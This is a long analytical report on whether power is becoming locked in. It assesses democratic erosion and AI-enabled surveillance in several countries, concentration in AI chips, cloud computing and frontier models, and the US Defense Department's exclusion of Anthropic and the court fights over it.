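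Party loyalty is a milder explanation for the fall in legislative constraints, but it probably can't explain the fall alone. A Congress that shares the president's party may decline to oppose him because it agrees with him or because its members fear his voters. It keeps its powers and can use them again after an election. To the extent that this explains the low score, the score reflects who controlled Congress in 2025 rather than lasting damage. But each party has controlled both the White House and Congress many times in the past century, and V-Dem's score for these constraints was never so low in that period.

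V-Dem puts American democracy back at its 1965 level, but Nord and colleagues say that today's problems are different. Until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Very different faults can produce the same index score, even though the loss of congressional oversight is easier to reverse than the exclusion of millions of voters.

The Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky goes further than V-Dem and says that the United States now has a form of authoritarianism. He is best known for the idea of competitive authoritarianism, in which rulers abuse the state to tilt elections but can still lose them. Because oppositions can win under such regimes, as one did against Orbán in Hungary, an opposition victory does not refute Levitsky's description, though it counts heavily against lock-in.

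### AI in American immigration enforcement

The US federal government uses AI most aggressively against immigrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays the data company Palantir for ImmigrationOS, which draws on government records to help officers choose whom to deport. Officers can use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face in the street and search federal databases for a match. In 2025 the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so it could revoke their visas.

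These tools make it easier to find people, and fear of being found may silence others. A foreign student who knows that software scans her posts has a strong reason not to write about Gaza. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the policy of arresting and deporting foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment, and the government appealed.

But enforcement still depended on large numbers of armed officers. According to V-Dem, when the government concentrated them in Minneapolis and St Paul in early 2026, they made more than 4,000 arrests and shot two people dead. Most of the people these systems target cannot vote, and there is no evidence that the systems helped the president's party keep power. The longer-term danger is that a later leader could use the same systems against political opponents.

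The government has also shed staff who might have resisted. About 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, some because the administration considered them disloyal and removed them. Their departure would matter more if AI took over their work, but the main effect so far has been the loss of experienced staff.

### What the courts and the midterms show

American courts have ruled against Trump on important matters, and he has often but not always complied. Four federal judges struck down his orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that many of his tariffs were illegal. The government stopped collecting them, but Trump immediately imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law, which Nord and colleagues regard as evasion. They also report that the administration has ignored some court orders and that the Supreme Court has widened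 the president's control over spending.

The November 2026 elections were a more direct test. Trump had tried to change the voting rules by executive order, but courts blocked much of it. The Justice Department sued 24 states for their voter lists, and the FBI searched an election warehouse in Georgia. Before the vote, Trump warned of mass voting by noncitizens and filed lawsuits in Alaska and California. His party then lost both houses, and he said he would accept the results, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*.

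Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that Democrats took seven Republican Senate seats in the midterm elections, giving them at least 54 of 100, and were on course for about 255 of the 435 House seats. A president's party nearly always loses House seats in midterms, and this pattern held even though the president had worked to gain control over how states run elections.

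Nord and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of episodes of autocratization in recent decades have been reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. The United States is at about that point now. The new Congress can investigate the administration and deny it funding. It cannot easily overrule or remove the president, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses and conviction after impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate. Until January 2029, Trump will keep the powers he used most in 2025. The 2028 presidential election will be a harder test, because control of the executive branch will be at stake.

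### India

India's government also lost ground in its last national election, in 2024. Modi has been prime minister since 2014, and his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) fell from 303 of the 543 seats to 240. It lost its majority and had to govern with smaller parties. The government rejects V-Dem's classification of India as an electoral autocracy.

The result shows that Indian voters could still punish the government, but the contest was unequal, and the methods that made it so do not require AI. Weeks before the vote, a federal agency arrested Arvind Kejriwal, the chief minister of Delhi and a leading opponent of Modi, and the tax authorities froze accounts of Congress, the main opposition party. Government allies own much of the television news. Indian authorities also shut down the internet more often than those in almost any other country, usually in particular districts.

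After riots in Delhi in 2020, India's home minister told parliament that face recognition had helped identify more than 1,100 people. Delhi's police later disclosed that they treated an 80% similarity score as a positive match, a low threshold that is likely to implicate innocent people. Police use of face recognition may deter some people from protesting, but nobody has measured how much.

Software may matter more to Indian democracy when officials use it to decide who can vote. In 2025 the Election Commission began an intensive revision of the voter rolls, which cut Bihar's roll by almost five million names. In West Bengal, software flagged more than ten million entries for "logical discrepancies", such as a parent's name that did not match older records. In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the names so that people could respond. Dead and duplicate voters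 do need to be removed, and being flagged does not by itself take a voter off the roll. But if even 5% of ten million flags were wrong, half a million genuine voters would be at risk, and the poor are the least likely to have papers that prove a mistake.

India is not currently locked in. State elections, coalition partners and the Supreme Court constrain the government to some degree, and the next national election is due by 2029. This assessment would need to change if the opposition came to believe that the voter rolls excluded its supporters.

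### El Salvador

Nayib Bukele has removed the checks on his power faster than Orbán did. He became president in 2019, and his party won a two-thirds majority in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional court. The replacement judges allowed Bukele to run again, although the constitution forbade consecutive terms. In 2024 he won about 85% of the vote, and his party took 54 of the 60 seats. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, lengthened the term to six years and brought the next election forward to 2027.

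Bukele is extremely popular because the murder rate has collapsed in El Salvador, which was among the most violent countries in the world a decade ago. Since March 2022 he has governed under a state of emergency that lets police arrest people without a warrant. They have detained more than 85,000 people, well over 1% of the population, many of whom had no proven connection to gangs.

El Salvador's government did this with soldiers, police and prisons. Investigators found Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in 2022, but the government has relied far more on arrests and on a 2025 law that taxes foreign donations to civic groups. President Bukele has agreed to put Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into thousands of public schools. That could one day give the government some influence over what children learn about it, but there is no evidence yet that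 it has.

Bukele's popularity makes the case hard to judge. Nobody has seriously tried to remove him, and he does not need to rig an election he would win fairly. Useful evidence will come when Salvadorans tire of him. By then he will control the courts, the prosecutors and probably the electoral authority, so partial lock-in seems more likely than not, though confidence in that judgment must be low until he faces an election he could lose.

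### Uganda and Mauritius

African governments buy surveillance technology from China, Israel, Europe and the United States. The export study described earlier could not establish that such purchases weaken a country's institutions. Uganda and Mauritius both bought camera networks from the Chinese company Huawei, with opposite political results.

Yoweri Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986. His police bought a $126 million Huawei camera system that can recognise faces. In November 2020 the police arrested his main challenger, the singer Bobi Wine, and at least 54 people died in the protests that followed. The police said afterwards that they had used the cameras to track down suspects. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that Huawei employees helped Ugandan officials break into Wine's messages, which the company denied.

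The older methods still mattered most. Soldiers fired on the crowds in 2020. The government cut public internet access two days before the January 2026 election, which officials said Museveni had won with about 72% of the vote. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2025 that military courts could not try civilians, but within months parliament passed a law allowing them to do so again. Museveni is 82 and his son commands the army, so a succession struggle is the most likely route to change.

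Mauritius, an island nation of 1.3 million people, installed about 4,000 Huawei cameras. According to Nord and colleagues, its government also censored the media, harassed journalists and tapped phones, and V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy in 2023. Shortly before the November 2024 election, someone leaked recordings of tapped calls. The authorities ordered social media blocked, then withdrew the order within about a day. The opposition won 60 of the 62 directly elected seats, and by 2025 Mauritius was a democracy again. Its improvement was the largest of any country V-Dem lists as recovering from a decline.

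Mauritius had a long record of changing governments through elections, and Uganda has never had such a record. Two cases are too few to prove that this difference mattered more than the cameras, but they show that buying a modern surveillance system is not enough to keep a government in office.

As before, the confidence levels below refer to whether ordinary means can still remove those in power. Regime types come from V-Dem's data for 2025.

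| Case | Regime type | Digital tools | Last serious test | Remaining route to reversal | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy, before the change of government | Phone spyware, AI campaign videos; small AI share | April 2026 election, which the government lost | Elections, referendum on a new constitution | Not locked in; high |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Face recognition, linked databases, social media searches; large AI share in immigration enforcement | November 2026 elections, in which the president's party lost Congress | Elections, Congress, courts, state governments | Not locked in; high |
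| India | Electoral autocracy, which the government disputes | Local shutdowns, face recognition, software checks of voter rolls; moderate AI share | 2024 election, in which the ruling party lost its majority | National and state elections, coalition partners, Supreme Court | Not locked in; medium |
| El Salvador | Electoral autocracy | Phone spyware; small AI share | None since the president's party took over the courts in 2021 | 2027 election, loss of popularity, split in the ruling party | Partial lock-in more likely than not; low |
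| Uganda | Electoral autocracy | Cameras with face recognition, shutdowns; small AI share | January 2026 election, held during an internet shutdown | Succession, split in the army or ruling family | Partial lock-in; high |
| Mauritius | Electoral democracy | Camera network, phone tapping; small AI share | 2024 election, which the government lost | Elections, courts | Not locked in; high |

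## Corporate concentration in chips, cloud services and AI models

The companies that supply the AI industry's equipment are much harder to displace than the companies that build its models. One Dutch firm makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips, and Nvidia has led the market for AI processors for more than a decade. But the most capable AI model usually keeps its lead for less than two months.

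Every AI product depends on a chain of suppliers. Chip manufacturers make processors using lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Cloud companies put the processors in data centres and rent out the computing power. AI developers use that power to train models, which reach users through applications such as chatbots and coding tools. A company may have many rivals at its own stage of the chain and still depend on a supplier that has none.

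### Lithography

The Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines since chipmakers began using them in large-scale production around 2019. The machines print very fine circuits with light of a very short wavelength, which they create by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. ASML's newest machine costs nearly $400 million.

Newcomers would need many years and a great deal of money. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades, with help from specialised suppliers such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Nikon and Canon, which led the lithography market before ASML, gave up on EUV and now sell machines for less advanced chips.

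ASML's nearest rival is a Chinese state project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell EUV machines to China, so Chinese manufacturers print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. China has strong reasons to replace ASML and has spent heavily trying, so its failure so far to do so is good evidence of how entrenched ASML is.

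### Chip manufacture

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of this contract manufacturing at about 70% in 2025, with Samsung second at about 7%. TSMC makes almost all the leading AI processors, including those Google and Amazon designed to reduce their dependence on Nvidia.

TSMC has led contract manufacturing since it pioneered the business in 1987, but it gained its technological lead only in the late 2010s. Intel had made the world's most advanced chips for decades until delays in its factories let TSMC overtake it. High entry costs did not protect Intel from a rival that was already in the industry.

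Few companies can enter advanced chip manufacturing, because a factory costs $20 billion or more and takes years to build. Customers find it hard to switch manufacturers, because engineers design each chip for one manufacturer's process, and adapting it to another usually takes more than a year. Some customers do use other manufacturers. In July 2025, for example, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla.

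### AI processors

Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. It has led since 2012, when researchers in Toronto used two of its graphics cards to train a neural network that easily won an image-recognition contest.

Software is the main obstacle to switching from Nvidia's chips to a competitor's. Programmers have built AI tools on Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007, and code written for it needs reworking before it runs well on other chips. Programmers learn CUDA because most AI chips are Nvidia's, and buyers choose Nvidia partly because programmers know CUDA. This resembles David's account of QWERTY, except that CUDA has an owner, Nvidia, with the money to defend it.

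The largest buyers of AI chips can afford to move away from Nvidia. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, processors it designs itself, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A developer can therefore build frontier models without relying on Nvidia. TechTarget's *GenAI drives $119B cloud revenue in Q4* reports that Amazon's chip business was bringing in more than $10 billion a year, though this includes general-purpose chips.

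Google used to keep its TPU chips in its own data centres and rent them out. It now also sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, and these sales contributed noticeably to its cloud revenue growth, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Google therefore competes more directly with Nvidia. But even a rival that designs a better chip has to compete with Nvidia for production capacity at TSMC.

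### Cloud computing and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched the modern cloud business in 2006 and still leads it. The market grew by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and AI-specific services made up about a third of it, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported by TelecomTV.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Squaring gives large companies more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal companies scores 100. The shares below are from TelecomTV and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

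| Cloud provider | Share, third quarter of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2% | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2% | 4 |
| Total | 76% | 1,342 |

Many smaller companies share the other 24%. If none of them has more than 3%, they add at most 72 points, so the index for cloud computing is between 1,342 and 1,414. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about seven for cloud computing. In AI processors, Nvidia's share alone contributes 6,889 points, equivalent to fewer than one and a half equal-sized companies.

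The result depends on what counts as cloud computing. Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025) estimates that the three largest providers had 32%, 22% and 11% of the market in the third quarter of 2025. The squares of those shares add up to 1,629, compared with 1,410 for Synergy's shares in the same quarter. That 219-point difference is larger than the 117-point fall in Synergy's figure over the following year, to 1,293.

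AWS is losing share of the cloud infrastructure market. It had more than 32% in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), and in the past year its share fell by three percentage points while Google's rose by three. If those shifts continued, Google would overtake AWS in less than two years, although growth as fast as Google's rarely lasts.

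Competing at the scale of the three leaders is expensive. Early in 2026, AWS planned to invest $200 billion that year and Google at least $175 billion, according to IT-Online's *Hyperscalers drive strong growth in cloud infrastructure* (2026). Newcomers have entered the market by specialising. "Neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which mostly rent out AI processors, had 5% of the whole market in early 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating*, 2026). Some also promise to keep data and operations in one country, which Gartner (2026) says protects customers from foreign legal claims.

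Existing customers are slower to move because they have to transfer their data, rewrite programs that use a provider's own services, and retrain staff. Many have also signed long contracts, and at the end of 2025 AWS had $244 billion of orders still to fulfil. Since September 2025, customers in the European Union have had the right to leave on two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers won't be allowed to charge them for switching.

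The HHI doesn't measure any of these obstacles or show whether the leader changes. A market split 40%, 30% and 30% among three companies has an HHI of 3,400, whether the same company leads for twenty years or a different one leads every year. The index also doesn't account for companies that rely on one another. The table lists Google and SpaceX as competitors, but Google rents computing power from SpaceX.

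### How often the leading model changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 further models took the lead, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. If the chance of losing the lead was the same every week, it was about 9% a week. That is roughly twice the average autocracy's chance of falling in a year.

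These figures overstate how often the lead passes between companies, because a new top model often replaces one from the same developer. For example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini. Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4. OpenAI made five of the six models that held the lead longest.

Some of the changes in the lead are too small to mean much. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 to 161.00, but the margin of error on each score was several points. Epoch notes that several of the leads would last longer if only statistically significant changes were counted.

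Customers have changed suppliers too. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but such a large shift would be hard to explain if businesses could not switch suppliers.

The think-tank Brookings is more worried about dependence on model owners. Developers' applications reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which the model's owner can change or withdraw. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) says that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how developers reached GPT-3.5. It also cites research showing that closed models, which only their owners can run, get about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models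 are often cheaper.

Brookings attributes these shares to lock-in, but quality and price also help explain them. Open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and some customers will pay to avoid that gap. Open models would also earn less revenue than closed ones for the same usage because they cost less.

### Whether rotation among a few companies is competition

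OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete in a way that benefits customers. If one of them raises its prices or lets its models fall behind, customers can switch to another within weeks or months, so no single developer has a locked-in position.

The developers could still be entrenched as a group even if the leader keeps changing, because they want similar things from governments, buy chips from the same few suppliers and are subject to the same government. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A French or Indian company that is unhappy with one American supplier can switch to another, but it could lose access to all of them at once if the US government restricted exports of AI services.

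Whether outsiders can join the group is a better test of its position. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and now competes for the lead. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, got close within two years but did not keep up. In August 2026, Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. Both companies needed billions of dollars from investors, so very few others can enter.

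Matching last year's leading models takes much less computing power than training them did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, about the same as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

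Open-weight models limit how badly the leading AI companies can treat their customers, who could switch to an open model only a few months behind. This protection depends on developers continuing to publish their best models, and they may stop. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 but kept its more capable successor, Muse Spark, closed. Customers would also need computing hardware to run the models, which most would have to rent from a cloud company.

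### Applications

ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since OpenAI launched it in November 2022, even when other companies' models overtook OpenAI's. Most people do not switch chatbots every time a competitor gets a higher benchmark score.

ChatGPT's lead is shrinking, however. The web-analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to about 21%. TechTarget reports that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users in early 2026.

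A small team can build an application on a rented model, so the main barrier to entry is reaching users. Google has a large advantage because it can put Gemini in its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft can likewise put Copilot in its office software. A person can switch chatbots in minutes, though they may lose their saved conversations. Switching takes more work for a company that has connected an assistant to its documents and trained its staff to use it.

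### OpenAI and Cursor

Makers of applications also risk being cut off by the companies that supply their AI models. Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model.

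OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It points out that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

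OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. OpenAI may well have both distrusted Musk and wanted to help Codex.

OpenAI's threat to stop supplying models to Cursor was weaker than it looked. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released jointly with SpaceX's AI division in July. IDC notes that programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Those who did neither had about 75 days to adjust, under a contract they had never seen. European law would probably not have helped them, because its new rules on switching protect only customers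 who choose to leave a provider.

OpenAI then backed down, extending access when the deadline came. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra (The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections but has not given details. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent its data centres.

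OpenAI could disrupt a customer's business, but it also had something to lose by doing so. The outcome is only partly reassuring, because Cursor had an unusually powerful owner with its own models and computing power to offer. A small software company that received the same notice would have far less to bargain with.

### What could make a lead permanent

The most discussed way for one developer to leave the others behind is to use AI to do AI research. 80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then make further improvements faster. If this made progress ten times faster, a competitor four months behind would be missing the equivalent of 40 months of progress at today's speed.

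The competitor could still catch up four months later if it had a similar loop. The lead would last only if the leader's progress kept accelerating relative to everyone else's, or if the leader used its temporary advantage to hold others back. 80,000 Hours accepts that the loop might fizzle out, or that developers might come to rely less on expensive training, which would let more companies compete. Discoveries also leak when researchers change jobs, and even a very clever AI system would need computing power to test new ideas.

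Computing power is scarce enough that rivals rent it from each other. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity is available, and Google's contract is for $920 million a month, according to IBTimes UK. An owner could exploit this scarcity by refusing to rent to competitors. So far SpaceX has rented to them, partly because its own models did not need all the capacity. In 2025, Musk's company xAI reportedly used less than half of its Colossus data centre, and owning so much computing power was not enough to put it in the lead.

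A company that rents out computing power might be less willing to rent to competitors if its own AI models caught up. Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models, has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029. But Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection could therefore switch to a cheaper supplier, and SpaceX could cut off a competitor.

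Exclusive data could also protect a lead. Brookings fears that closed formats and exclusive licences will leave the most useful data with a small group of established companies. For example, a coding tool's records of which suggestions programmers accept could help its owner train better models, and the owner can refuse to sell them to competitors. There is little sign yet that such data has given anyone a lasting advantage, since the leading developers have kept overtaking one another despite having different users and data.

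Investment ties can strengthen suppliers that are already dominant. In a circular investment, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products, directly or through another company. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, points out that Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which pays SpaceX for the use of Nvidia's chips.

Such investments give Nvidia some influence over which start-ups can afford to compete, and give the start-ups a reason to keep using its products. They can also increase competition, because a company such as Reflection might never be able to train a large model without investors like Nvidia. But they make the industry more fragile, since weaker-than-expected demand for AI would reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments.

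Cloud companies have similar ties. Cyprus Mail links AWS's growth in 2025 to demand from Anthropic, and Microsoft's to its partnership with OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in these customers, so some of their strength in the cloud market depended on companies they had helped to fund.

Partners can renegotiate such ties, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in April 2026. Grande AI Hub's *OpenAI Traded the AGI Escape Hatch for an AWS Account* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, which removed a legal obstacle to a $50 billion agreement between OpenAI and Amazon. In return, Microsoft will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue for longer. Few start-ups that depend on a large investor are valuable enough to negotiate such an exchange, as OpenAI had become.

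### A verdict for each layer

The verdicts are based on the same four-question test as before. Courts count as a possible way to end a leading company's dominance, but whether governments would use the law against such companies is a separate matter.

| Layer | Leader and share | Time in the lead | Nearest rival | Main obstacle to leaving | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, 100% of EUV machines | About 7 years in EUV | Chinese prototype | No other supplier | Partial lock-in; medium |
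| Chip manufacture | TSMC, about 70% in 2025 | Since 1987; in technology, since the late 2010s | Samsung, with Intel trying to return | Redesigning chips, scarce advanced factories | Entrenched but probably not locked in; low |
| AI processors | Nvidia, 83% by value in early 2026 | About 14 years | Google's TPUs | CUDA software | Not locked in; medium |
| Cloud computing | AWS, 26% in the third quarter of 2026 | 20 years | Microsoft, with Google growing faster | Moving data and programs, long contracts | Not locked in; high |
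| Frontier models | No stable leader; Anthropic had about 40% of business spending in 2025 | Median of seven weeks for a model | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for one another; open-weight models four months behind | Adapting applications to another model | No single company locked in; high. The group of leaders not locked in either; low |
| Applications | ChatGPT, about 65% of chatbot visits in January 2026 | 4 years | Gemini | Habit, saved data, links to company systems | Not locked in; medium |

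## How far governments depend on AI companies and whether law can undo it

Governments can still stop using a single AI company, though it takes effort. In 2026 the US Department of Defense removed Anthropic's models from its systems in about seven months. Dependence on a small group of companies, or on the country they all come from, is much harder to end. European governments rely heavily on American cloud and AI suppliers, and their own alternatives are small by comparison. Courts have been slow to help. The American cases against Google's search business and against Meta each took almost five years, and neither company had to sell anything.

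The remedy depends on whom a government relies on. If it relies on one company, it needs a second supplier. If it relies on a few companies, it needs new competitors or rules that bind them all. If it relies on a foreign state, switching companies may not help, because every available supplier may have to obey that state.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools American agencies used for classified work. Staff used its Claude models to sort intelligence, including during the war with Iran, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report on MyJoyOnline. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates.

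Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. No American company had received that label before, according to Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*.

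The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department stopped using Claude in early October, more than a month late. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* attributes the delay to removing Claude from Maven, but Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

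The Pentagon has made it easier to change suppliers again. On 1 May it agreed to put products from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon on its classified networks. New suppliers used to wait 18 months or more for approval, but some now get it in under three months, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, but he had an interest in saying so, and staff had told Reuters in the spring that they considered Claude superior.

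Anthropic's position in American defence was therefore not locked in. But few governments have the Pentagon's budget or so many domestic suppliers, and even the Pentagon kept Maven and replaced only the model inside it. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Replacing Palantir's platform would probably be much harder than replacing a model.

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a further level of dependence, in which an organisation can become tied to the AI models and tools that write its software, as well as to the software and the computers that run it. A ministry whose programs were written by one company's AI agents might need that company to repair them.

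### What the courts allowed the government to do

The government had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

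On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The law at issue there covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, while the one in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In April the same court had declined to intervene early, weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

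Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

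If the ruling stands, the government may be able to exclude any domestic supplier whose usage limits conflict with its needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. That would give other companies a reason to drop such limits. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, which The Intercept learned through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

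This case is evidence against corporate lock-in, but it adds to the concern about governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers are restrained by people who can refuse their orders. A supplier that refuses to support mass surveillance is a similar restraint, and the Pentagon removed it. A reasonable counterargument is that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide what their army may do. Congress could settle the question by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would not depend on any company's willingness to lose a customer.

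Anthropic could afford the exclusion. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business as a result, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

A company can also protect its position by influencing lawmakers. Two political networks with AI money spent more than $110 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, favours light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that they spent at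 least $54 million and $63 million respectively.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. But the winner had co-sponsored similar safety legislation in the state legislature, as columnist Gautam Mukunda pointed out in Bloomberg. Mukunda thinks the industry gained anyway, because every American politician now knows it will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes.

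The general election gave politicians reason to fear voters more. Shortly before the vote, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent over $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, against 10 of 17 for Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate is poor evidence of influence.

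Some of the largest donors to these campaigns were interested in much more than AI. Elon Musk gave more than $445 million. About half of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

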